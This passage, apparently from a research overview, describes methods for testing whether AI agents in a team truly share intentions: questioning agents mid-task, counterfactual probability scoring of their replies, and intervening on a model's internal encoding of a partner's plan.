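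Investigators can also question agents privately during a task. *CollabSim* (2026) compared agents' answers about the state of the task, their partners' intentions and their own plans. In three of four tasks, the answers agreed least about partners' intentions, particularly when agents had private information. If A ignores a change in B's plan, its answers could indicate whether it misunderstood the plan or understood it and carried on anyway. Only the second suggests that A doesn't care about fitting in with B. But the questions might prompt A to think about B, so some runs should omit them.

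A model's output probabilities can reveal influences that don't change its visible behaviour. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* describes a 2025 method that takes an agent's actual reply and calculates how probable each part of it would have been in a counterfactual context. An investigator could change only B's plan in A's context and use this method to measure how much less likely A's original next action becomes. A strategist would pay attention to B's plan too, so the investigator would have to repeat the measurement with A's own score at stake.

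It may also be possible to intervene inside the model, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with a coding model's sub-tasks. A similar experiment on a team might look for an agent's encoding of what its partner is about to do, replace it, and see whether the agent changes its own subplan. If the agent made a change that J required even though it lowered the agent's own score, that would be better evidence of a shared intention than anything the agent wrote.
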